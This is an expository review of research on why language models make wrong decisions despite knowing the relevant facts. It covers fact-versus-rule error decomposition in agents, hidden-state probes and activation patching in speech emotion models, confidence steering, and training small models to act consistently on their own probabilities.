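If testers give the model a list of correct facts without a trace, it doesn't have to extract the facts itself, so any error must come from applying the rules. Testers can also ask the model only about the facts and use a few lines of code to apply the rules to its answers. Any error must then come from a wrong fact.

When code applied the rules, the action was right in 99.6% of cases for Jev, 98.7% for Qwen3.8-27B and 100% for Clef. Giving Jev the correct facts fixes all 251 of its errors, and applying the rules correctly for it fixes all but about five. Jev is reliable at reading the facts and at applying the rules when it does only one of them, so separating the two steps is enough to remove nearly all its errors.

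Only the second replacement is a practical repair, because an agent at work has no one to supply the correct facts. Jev's maker, TypeSafe AI, also recommends this approach in its *Introduction*, which advises developers to ask narrow questions and combine the answers in code. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar boundary in other tasks, where Jev succeeds if the input contains enough information to judge the right option. For example, Jev picked the best reply in 98% of simple two-player games when given the opponent's move.

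A developer who wants the model to keep making the choice can add the model's own answers to the trace, which brought Jev to 96.8%. Adding them only when Jev's confidence in its first choice was below 0.7 gave 93.2% and required a second request in 38% of cases.

Its own answers raised GPT-6.1's accuracy only from 0.928 to 0.931, about four more correct actions in 1,200. If it missed the end of the fraud review in the invented case, its summary would list the order as under review, and it would pass the order to the fraud team again. Over the 1,200 cases, its summaries contained 114 wrong values. They could have corrected the 26 errors it made with all the facts right. Given the small gain, they either left most of those errors in place or caused nearly as many new ones.

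SimpleJev's accuracy rose by 27.6 points even though its summaries contained 148 wrong values, because it had made 539 errors and more than half of them followed irrelevant facts. An engineer can therefore use a model's own summary as a test. A large gain in accuracy suggests that the model had trouble using facts it could read, and if it misreads the facts, we would expect no gain. The useful repair for GPT-6.1 would be to improve its reading, for example by checking each fact against the trace a second time.

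### What a correct answer about a fact shows

The fact questions may change how a model reads. Asking whether the order is under fraud review directs the model to that part of the trace, but nothing directs it there when it chooses an action. It could miss the end of the review while choosing and still find it when asked, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the fact in its choice. The 131 errors in which OpenAI Decisions applied a false rule but answered every fact question correctly fit this explanation as well as they fit a failure to apply the rules.

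The summaries have the same weakness, because a list of the four rule facts also shows the model which facts matter. Listing the questions without answers would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues report that control only for a set of 2,783 cases from existing benchmarks. In those cases, the questions alone raised Jev's accuracy by 1.8 points and its own answers raised it by 2.1, so nearly all of the small gain came from the questions. In the generated cases, though, Jev scored 100% on a list that mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, so once the trace was gone, it didn't need the relevant facts picked out for it.

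The order of the options could also matter. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options turned many more correct decisions into errors than repeating the question in the same order did. Li and colleagues prepared cases with reordered options but did not analyse them, so some of the errors they classify as skipped rules may come from an action's position in the list.

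### Cases without a list of rules

The larger part of the study used 19,663 cases from simulated environments, customer service and coding. The six most accurate systems answered every fact question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action. These figures are weaker evidence of faulty decisions than the results on generated cases, because the questions didn't cover everything the decisions required. When the researchers replayed the simulated cases, they also found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the ones they had marked correct.

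Adding facts also helped less in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Jev chose correctly in 71.6% of 644 cases. Listing the facts that a planner would need added 5.3 points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching a particular object, added 16.3. Jev named the right sub-goal itself in only 66.8% of cases. Code can't supply that step as easily as it applies a refund policy, because nobody has written down rules that determine the next sub-goal. Extra facts could also reduce accuracy. When a model had seen one object it needed but not another, the list of facts included places it hadn't searched. Gemma often searched those places instead of fetching the object it had seen, and its accuracy on those cases fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

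The customer-service cases are closer to the generated ones because a written policy governs them. The researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every fact question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act for patients over long tasks, similarly reports that agents opened the guide explaining when they need consent in 76% of runs, and that those that had read it still often broke its rules. But nobody asked these agents about the facts at the moment they acted, so they may have misapplied the rule or wrongly believed that the patient had already agreed.

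## Speech emotion recognition: locating the loss inside a model

If a model is open, researchers can record its internal activations when it chooses an action to study what information it had at that moment, which fact questions can't show. Peng and Nuchged (2026) did this in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, using models that name a speaker's emotion from a recording. They measured how much information about the emotion was left at each step between the activations and the answer.

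### From hidden state to answer

A language model represents its input as hidden states, long lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer. After the last layer, it multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed table of weights, the output head, to get a score, or logit, for every symbol it could produce next. In these experiments, the model produced the symbol with the highest score. If a prompt offers A for happy, B for sad, C for angry and D for neutral, the model answers with the highest-scoring letter, unless another symbol scores higher.

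The choice between the four letters depends only on three differences between their scores, because adding the same amount to all four would not change which is highest. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so it can hold information about the speaker's emotion that does not affect the scores. The scores can also reflect the emotion without the right letter scoring highest.

### Two gaps in ten conditions

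Peng and Nuchged tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of recordings by actors: 4,900 clips from 91 speakers (CREMA-D) and 10,073 clips from ten speakers (VESUS). Each model heard every clip four times, with the emotions assigned to the letters in a different order each time. The researchers compared four accuracies:

- Answers: how often the model's answer was right.
- Highest score: how often the right letter had the highest score of the four.
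- Trained rule: the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only the three differences between scores. It can reweight them and add constants.
- Decoder: the accuracy of the same kind of classifier when it sees the whole hidden state.

Both classifiers were trained on the correct labels and tested on new speakers. In every condition, the models' answers were as accurate as their highest-scoring options, so turning the scores into a letter did not reduce accuracy.

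The decision-rule gap is how much more accurate the trained rule is than picking the highest score. The readout-coverage gap is how much more accurate the decoder is than the trained rule. The model's accuracy plus the two gaps equals the decoder's accuracy, apart from rounding.

| Model | Recordings | Answers (%) | Decision-rule gap (points) | Readout-coverage gap (points) | Decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
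| Audio-Flamingo-3 | CREMA-D | 90.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | CREMA-D | 70.3 | 19.7 | 6.0 | 95.9 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | VESUS | 56.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | CREMA-D | 52.7 | 20.7 | 13.8 | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | CREMA-D | 39.9 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 85.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | VESUS | 37.0 | 4.0 | 25.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | VESUS | 36.8 | 6.8 | 16.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | VESUS | 35.9 | 7.1 | 19.9 | 62.9 |
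| Phi-4-MM | CREMA-D | 27.9 | 7.5 | 36.8 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-MM | VESUS | 25.9 | 2.6 | 28.0 | 56.6 |

On average, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time, while the decoder reached 75.2%. The decision-rule gap accounts for 9.7 of the 27.8 points between them, and the readout-coverage gap accounts for the other 18.1. Both gaps were clearly above zero in every condition.

The answers alone would not have shown which gap was larger. Kimi-Audio was about equally accurate on the two sets of recordings, but a better rule for using its scores would add 18.6 points on one set and only 4.0 on the other. Phi-4-MM did little better than guessing on CREMA-D, and the trained rule reached only 35.4%, so adjusting the model's scores could not repair most of the loss.

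The readout-coverage gap is harder to interpret because the decoder has thousands of inputs and the trained rule has three. A more flexible classifier using the same three differences still fell short of the decoder in all ten conditions, but some of the decoder's advantage may come from its larger number of inputs.

### Subtracting a constant preference

One possible cause of a decision-rule gap is a constant preference for one label. Suppose a model has to choose between happy, sad and angry, and a batch of clips contains equal numbers of each. Averaged over the batch, the model gives happy a probability of 60% and the other two 20% each. Peng and Nuchged's correction adds an offset to each label's score:

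offset = average of the log probabilities of all labels − log probability of this label,

where each probability is the model's average over the batch. Here is the effect on a clip of a sad speaker:

| | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability over the batch | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Offset | −0.73 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Scores for this clip | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Corrected scores | 1.27 | 1.87 | 0.57 |

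The offsets change the model's answer from "happy" to "sad". They lower the score for "happy" by log 3, or 1.10, relative to the other two labels, because the model gives "happy" three times the probability of either one on average. A clip with scores of 3.0 for "happy" and 0.5 and 0.2 for the other labels would still get the answer "happy".

The correction uses no labels, but it assumes that the emotions are equally common, which was nearly true of these recordings. If 60% of the speakers really were happy, the model's average would match the base rate, and subtracting it could make the answers worse. The correction also needs a batch of similar clips, for which Peng and Nuchged used the test clips.

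It improved the models' answers in all ten conditions, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. These gains are 0.27 to 0.87 of the supervised decision-rule gap, the improvement from the rule trained with labels. Peng and Nuchged suggest that the rest of the gap reflects errors that a constant cannot fix, such as scores that vary too much for one emotion and too little for another.

The offsets may also be too small when a model is confident. Suppose there are only two labels, happy and sad, and the score for happy leads by 3 on happy clips and trails by 3 on sad ones. A constant preference adds 1 to the happy score, so the differences become 4 and −2. The average probability of happy is still only 55%, so the correction removes 0.2 of the preference instead of the full 1. This may be why the correction recovered the smallest share for Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, the most accurate model in the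 study.

A model's constant preference for one answer can hide nearly all its information about which answer is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small text model, Qwen3-0.6B, on whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. But its score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.89). Moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mainly by shifting the scores while largely preserving their order.

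### What kind of fault the preference is

Peng and Nuchged call the loss at this step "decision-rule misalignment", but a constant preference for one label need not come from the decision rule. Adding a constant to a label's score has the same effect as raising the label's prior odds or the penalty for missing it. We can't tell from the scores which of these explains the preference, just as we couldn't tell from the chest-pain chatbot's decisions.

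Reordering the options, as in the tests of triage models, can show whether the model prefers a letter, such as A, rather than a particular emotion. Peng and Nuchged calculated separate offsets for each order, so their gains include the effects of correcting both kinds of preference.

The trained rule can also do more than remove a preference. For example, it might learn that a fairly high score for angry often means the speaker is happy. Correcting that would be closer to reweighting evidence than to changing a threshold.

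### Averages and individual errors

Peng and Nuchged warn that the gaps describe a model's performance on a whole dataset and are not mutually exclusive explanations of individual errors. Their correction shows why. It changed 35% of Phi-4-MM's answers on CREMA-D but raised accuracy by only 4.0 points, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. On the same recordings, it changed 14.0% of Qwen2-Audio's answers and raised accuracy by 11.5 points, so at least four in five changes turned a wrong answer into a right one.

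Both faults can also affect a single clip, when the evidence in the scores is weak and a preference outweighs it. To explain one wrong answer, an engineer would have to rerun that clip with each repair.

### What a probe can establish

The hidden-state decoder is a probe trained on the correct labels, so it may extract information that the model never uses. This is also the main objection to the poker probes.

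Ten simple measurements of a recording, such as its loudness, pitch and duration, were enough to identify the emotion in 64% of CREMA-D clips without a language model. Loudness alone separated angry from sad clips with an AUROC of 0.98. A hidden state that only encoded loudness could therefore seem to contain a judgement about emotion.

Peng and Nuchged tested this on a decoder limited to three directions in the hidden state that lie outside the part the output head uses to score the options. Equalising the loudness of the clips changed the decoder's accuracy by at most 2.2 points. After they removed everything they could predict from 20 acoustic measurements, its accuracy was still 35% to 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. But accuracy fell from 67% to 35% for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, the case with the largest readout-coverage gap, so much of what the decoder found there may have been simple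 properties of the sound. However, people express anger partly by speaking loudly, so this control also removes evidence of emotion.

Other studies use different controls. Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier directly on the game information in the prompt. The classifier stayed near chance on two of the hidden facts that their probes could recover, which suggests that the models had done some of the inference themselves. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. They also had a model track an ant's moves on a grid. On long paths, where the model couldn't keep track, the probe scored only 0.58 (chance is 0.5), so probes do not always find an answer.

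None of these controls shows that a model uses the information. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that, in medical triage, a probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's answers identified only 45% of the hazards.

### Replacing part of the hidden state

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose an actor says the same sentence once sadly and once angrily. Researchers run the model on the sad recording, replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from the angry run, and see whether the answer changes to "angry".

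Peng and Nuchged did this in a late layer with 400 clips per condition. Replacing the part that lines up with the option scores changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the same size. They then replaced the four directions outside that part that were most informative about emotion. This changed the answer at most 2.1 points more often than the random replacement, and it detectably moved answers towards the other recording's emotion in only one condition.

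Replacing the entire hidden state changed between 14% and 88% of answers, so the later layers could respond to changes. The model therefore seems to make little use of the information that the decoder found in those four directions. That information did have some effect in Qwen2-Audio, where replacing it further from the output shifted the scores towards the other recording's emotion, but usually not enough to change the answer.

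A weak effect like this does not show that a model ignores the information, which could be spread over more directions or stored in a form that a linear decoder misses. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports the same ambiguity for models that did not clearly respond to steering, which adds a vector to the activations. An intervention can also disturb other computations. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a direction that researchers used to try to correct medical errors shared 88% of its signal with computation that the task needed. A probe's confidence in identifying an error did not correlate with how much steering changed the result.

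### Steering a model's confidence

Steering can also test whether an internal probability drives decisions. In an early experiment, *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) built a vector from the activations that came before uncertain choices in a bandit problem. Adding this vector made the model explore more and express more uncertainty in its written reasoning.

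Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a vector by averaging the activations from 25 questions the model answered confidently and subtracting the average from 25 it answered less confidently. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not just separate right answers from wrong ones.

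Kumaran and colleagues then tried the vector on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice.

This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe can provide, but it is less clear that the researchers changed a belief. They defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option, so the vector may only have pushed the model towards or away from abstaining.

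The 67% has a similar problem. The model abstains when the fifth option is more probable than any of the four answers. The change in confidence is measured as the change in the gap between the fifth option's probability and that of the most probable answer, so it must account for much of the change in abstention. The shares also add up to over 130% once the remaining direct effect, 39% of the total, is included, so they aren't parts of a whole.

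Kumaran and colleagues have other evidence that avoids this circularity. They measured four models' confidence before offering the option to abstain, and that confidence predicted which questions the models later declined. GPT-4o, for example, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But this evidence is correlational, and they steered only Gemma.

A stricter experiment would build the vector from questions with no abstain option, then add it on questions that have one. A vector that merely favoured or suppressed abstaining should have little effect. If the vector represented a belief about being right, it should also change the odds at which the model would bet on its answer.

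## Training small models to act on their own beliefs

Engineers can also locate a fault by training a model to correct one step and seeing which errors disappear. If they teach it to act on its own probabilities without changing them, any improvement in its decisions can't come from better knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues tried this on six small open models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5. Organisations use such models when their data can't leave the premises or each answer has to be cheap.

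### One student, eight ways to put the decision

The researchers took 20 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted or a machine failed. They turned ten records from each into short descriptions, which gave 200 cases. One describes a 27-year-old student with no scholarship who passed none of nine courses in two semesters.

Each model first read a description of the student and gave the probability that the student would drop out, with no mention of a decision. The average of five such answers was taken as the model's original belief. In a new conversation, the model read the same description with a decision to make, and stated a probability and an action together.

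Five pairs of costs set thresholds between 9.1% and 90.9%. In the student's case, needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The researchers expressed each pair of costs in eight framings, two from each of four classes:

| Class | Framings | The same threshold of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 to avoid a possible loss of 1,100 |
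| Hedge | Betting, trading | Stake 100 to win 1,000 |
| Certain or conditional payment | Contingency, holdout | Take 100 now, or 1,100 only if the student drops out |
| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio, utility ratio | One mistake is ten times as bad as the other |

The choice between payments, for example, breaks even at 1/11, because 1,100 × 1/11 is 100. No prompt stated the threshold. With two repetitions, each way of prompting a model had 16,000 decision prompts.

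### Separating a changed belief from a wrong action

Suppose a model's original belief is that the student has a 90% chance of dropping out. Here are five invented responses to the prompt with a threshold of 9.1%:

| Response | Belief stated with the action | Action | Change in belief (points) | Action contradicts stated belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Intervene | 0 | No |
| 2 | 60% | Intervene | 30 | No |
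| 3 | 5% | Hold | 85 | No |
| 4 | 90% | Hold | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 70% | Hold | 20 | Yes |

The belief distortion error is the average size of the change in belief, here 27 percentage points. The belief-conditional decision error is the share of actions that contradict the belief stated with them, here two of the five. Someone who looked only at the actions would see the same mistake in responses 3, 4 and 5, and no mistake in response 2.

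The distortion error does not record the direction of the change, which would also help to explain why it happened. If the stated probability rose whenever a missed dropout became more costly, it would seem to reflect harm as well as likelihood. A drift towards 50% whatever the costs would suggest another cause, such as distraction by the longer prompt.

A model's answers also vary by chance, so some change would appear even if the payoffs had no effect. Write σ_C for the standard deviation of repeated answers to the decision prompt and σ_A for that of repeated answers to the original question. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the expected change from noise alone is

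floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The 5 is there because averaging five answers cuts their variance to a fifth, and √(2/π), about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute change. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the floor is 8.7 points. The researchers then remove the noise by subtracting squares:

excess distortion = √(distortion error² − floor²),

or zero if the floor is larger. A measured distortion of 20 points would leave an excess of 18. The adjustment is approximate. When the models answered without reasoning, about half of the repeated pairs were identical, which doesn't fit a bell curve.

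### The untrained models

When the researchers asked for only a probability and an action, with no reasoning, every model contradicted its stated belief in a quarter to half of its decisions, compared with half for choosing by coin toss. The larger models were hardly better than the smaller ones. The payoffs also shifted the models' stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than noise alone would.

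Reasoning step by step reduced contradictions to 5% to 8% of decisions for Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B. These three could mostly apply the costs if they wrote out the calculation. The smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with worked examples in the prompt. Across all six models, beliefs still shifted by 10 to 27 points with reasoning or worked examples.

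Some contradictions may reflect preferences that the scoring doesn't account for. Without the step-by-step instructions, only the two abstract framings included an instruction to go by expected cost or reward. Suppose a model believes an event has a 7% probability and buys insurance that breaks even at 9.1%. The measure counts this as a contradiction, but cautious people often buy insurance on such terms. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain why models often require a higher probability before they bet.

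Caution should mainly affect decisions near the threshold, so the size of each contradiction matters too. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* measures this size as the distance between the stated probability and the threshold whenever the model chooses wrongly. Buying the insurance would count as 2.1 points, and withholding support from the student at 90% as about 81.

### What the training corrected

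Yamin and colleagues trained each model to state its original belief and choose the action that follows from it. The target probability is always 90%. The target action is to intervene when the threshold is 9.1% and to hold when it is 90.9%.

Holding the belief fixed prevents a model from becoming consistent by changing its stated belief to match its action. If the training had rewarded only agreement between belief and action, a model that wrongly held back support could have learned to state a probability of 5% and go on holding back, and it would have scored perfectly on the second measure. Prompts can also change a model's beliefs and apparent costs together, as in the diagnosis study, so the researchers needed to obtain the belief before showing any payoffs.

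They trained two versions. The direct version learned to give only the probability and the action. The step-by-step version learned to repeat the model's own reasoning about the evidence and then work through a program-written calculation of the payoffs. For the student, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for holding and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for intervening.

To test whether the training transferred, the researchers excluded five subjects from it: wildfires, gamma-ray signals, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. They also trained each version eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In some runs the two framings made up a whole class, such as betting and trading, and in the others they came from different classes, so a similar framing stayed in the training.

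Direct training reduced both errors for every model, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The excess shift in belief fell to between 2 and 12 points. Contradictions became less common, but they still made up 16% to 43% of decisions when a whole class of framings was new.

Step-by-step training gave the most consistent decisions on familiar framings, where the three models that already reasoned well contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time. But on new classes of framing, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had with step-by-step prompting alone. They may have learned to force unfamiliar payoffs into a familiar calculation.

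### What transferred

The two skills transferred differently. These are the results for direct training:

| Error | New subject | New framing |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts stated belief | Within 3 points of familiar subjects for five models, lower for the sixth | Higher for every model |
| Belief shifts when payoffs appear | Two to three times as large | At most 2 points larger |

Psychologists call a crossed pattern like this a double dissociation, and it rules out some simple explanations. Suppose both errors came from one weakness, such as confusion over unfamiliar prompts. New framings cause more contradictions, so they would have to confuse the models more than new subjects do. But new subjects shift beliefs more, so they would also have to confuse the models more than new framings do, which is impossible. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this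 in general, assuming only that neither error ever falls as the weakness grows.

The pattern doesn't establish that a model has one mechanism for beliefs and another for decisions. Researchers once took similar results as evidence that people have separate memory systems for words and for positions in space. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced such results in a memory model without separate systems by assuming that the tasks differed mainly in the features people encode. *Systemic neuropsychology* likewise cites a long literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without separable parts.

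The way this experiment builds its prompts could produce much of the pattern. A new framing changes the text about payoffs, which the model needs to choose an action, while a new subject changes the evidence it needs to form a belief. We expect a model to do worse at whichever step depends on unfamiliar text, whether or not it handles the two steps separately. The decision error also takes the stated belief as given, so a wrong belief about a new subject does not increase it.

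The models may also have learned how to respond to specific amounts rather than a general decision rule. The researchers used the same five pairs of costs in training and testing, and always set the certain amount at 100. A model could therefore learn that "stake 100 to win 1,000" means betting unless the event is very unlikely, without learning how to find a threshold. This would work on any subject, because the amounts stay the same, but would fail on framings that present them in a new way. Testing the trained models on a threshold absent from training, such as 30%, would help show which they had learned.

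The evidence about new subjects is weaker than the evidence about new framings. Every framing was new in some runs and familiar in others, but the same five subjects were new every time. The models may have less stable beliefs about gamma-ray showers than about students, with or without training. They may also have memorised some beliefs about the familiar subjects. Yamin and colleagues kept repetitions of training items out of the test set, but they don't say whether they also excluded versions of the same case with other costs or framings. If they didn't, a model could have learned to answer "90%" for a particular student in training and repeated it in the test.

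Larger models provide some independent evidence that ignoring penalties when deciding whether to answer is a separate fault from changing stated confidence in response to them. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* showed only the first fault. They largely ignored penalties in their decisions, but their stated confidence stayed nearly constant as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points.

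Training the two skills separately would be the most direct test of whether the faults are separable. Yamin and colleagues always trained belief and action together. They could instead train one copy of a model only to state its original probability when payoffs are present, and another only to choose an action for a probability given in the prompt. If the faults are separable, each kind of training should reduce one error and leave the other roughly unchanged.

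### Preserving a belief or ignoring the payoffs

A model can also keep its probability steady by ignoring everything in the prompt about payoffs. This is harmless in the experiment, where the researchers paired every case with every set of payoffs, so the payoffs contain no evidence about the outcome. In other settings, payoffs often do contain such evidence. A bookmaker who offers ten to one against a dropout presumably thinks it unlikely, and an insurer who doubles a premium may have learned something about the risk. Some of the shift in the untrained models' beliefs may have been a reasonable response to such signals.

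Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods they compared had the side effect of reducing the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The effect also depended on the hint's position. In training, the hint always came before the question. One method reduced the influence of wrong hints on Llama-3.1-8B by 82% when they came before the answer options, but by only 17% when they came after.

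Yamin and colleagues' prompts always present the payoffs after the evidence. Putting the payoffs first would show whether the stability depends on their position. Another useful test would add a payoff that is itself evidence, such as a premium that the insurer raised after seeing the student's attendance record. A model that had learned to distinguish harm from likelihood should then raise its probability.

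### When a cost is missing

In a second experiment, the researchers withheld one or both costs in half of the prompts. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to state its probability, name any missing cost, and choose an action only if it had both costs.

If the student's prompt leaves out c, the cost of needless support, the threshold for intervening is c/(c + 1,000) and can't be calculated. A model that believes there is a 90% chance that support is needed should intervene if c is 100, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, but hold if c is 20,000, which gives 95.2%. The correct answer is therefore to decline to choose.

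That standard is stricter than ordinary good judgement. At a 90% chance of dropout, holding is better only if needless support costs more than 9,000, nine times as much as a missed dropout. An adviser who knew that the support took 45 minutes would reasonably assume it cost less and go ahead. The training discourages such assumptions, which is safer when a wrong guess could be expensive but less helpful when common sense is enough to decide.

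With direct prompting, the untrained models identified the missing information correctly in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After direct training, Gemma E2B scored 85% and the other five scored at least 93%, with Gemma 12B reaching 99.7%.

The wording made this task easier than it would be in practice. The prompt listed the possible gaps and asked the model to pick one, so the model didn't have to think of checking. Every sentence that stated a cost also said that one option "leaves you" some amount "worse off", and no irrelevant sentence did. All eight framings used this wording, so a model could succeed even on a framing it had never seen by looking for the phrase. Stating some of the costs in other words would test whether the model had learned more than to look for this phrase.

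The directly trained models learned to spot missing costs, but when both costs were present, they still contradicted their stated beliefs in 12% to 27% of decisions. The researchers therefore combined two trained copies of each model. The first reports what is missing, or passes the case on if nothing is. The second applies the costs step by step to the cases passed to it. It contradicted its beliefs in 2% to 18% of the complete cases it received.

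An answer counted as correct only if both the diagnosis and any required decision were right. By this measure, the combined system scored 88% to 99% for five of the six models, while the directly trained models scored 78% to 94% on their own. For Gemma E2B, the smallest Gemma model, the combined system was slightly less accurate. As with the System One models, separating the two steps usually worked better than having one model do both.

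### Coherent and wrong

None of these scores depends on whether the student drops out. If nearly all students with this record leave, a model that puts the probability of dropout at 5% both times and withholds support is badly wrong, but it has no error on either measure. Training would reinforce the mistake, because the target answer for this model is "5%, hold". If the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself and recommended support, training would remove those recommendations, even though they were correct by accident.

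In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured whether a model's probabilities contradict one another, as when it gives 40% to a small fall in a share price, 38% to a small rise and 82% to a small move in either direction. Someone could bet against those probabilities and profit whatever happened. The paper also gives an extreme example of a perfectly coherent forecaster, one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

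Across 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to make more accurate forecasts (rank correlation 0.91). But the guaranteed profit, which measures incoherence, differed by a factor of about 100 between models, while the mean squared error of the forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Acting consistently on a belief seems less closely tied to the belief's quality than coherence is to accuracy. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that the correlation between a model's calibration and the consistency of its actions averaged only 0.17 across tests of betting, tool use and responses to challenges.

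A correlation across models also doesn't show that making one model more coherent will make it more accurate. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising incoherence during training, which needs no data on outcomes. He warns that even if a model's probabilities and values satisfy every axiom of rational choice, "both could be terrible", so he would use the penalty alongside other kinds of training.

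The gap between coherence and accuracy is clear when a program applies the decision rule for the model. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used a program to decide, from each model's stated confidence, whether it should answer or decline very hard questions with heavy penalties for wrong answers. The average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.610 to −0.033 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and from −0.790 to −0.369 for a Qwen3 reasoning model. Declining every question would have scored zero, so the Qwen model still scored well below that with a perfect decision rule, because it was far too confident.

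Yamin and colleagues could make the same separation by training, because their datasets record the outcomes. They could train one copy of a model to act on its own beliefs and another to act on beliefs recalibrated against past outcomes, then compare the total loss from each copy's decisions on new cases. If the first copy did better than the original model, the original model's errors came at least partly from how it used its beliefs. If the second did better still, the beliefs were also making its decisions worse.
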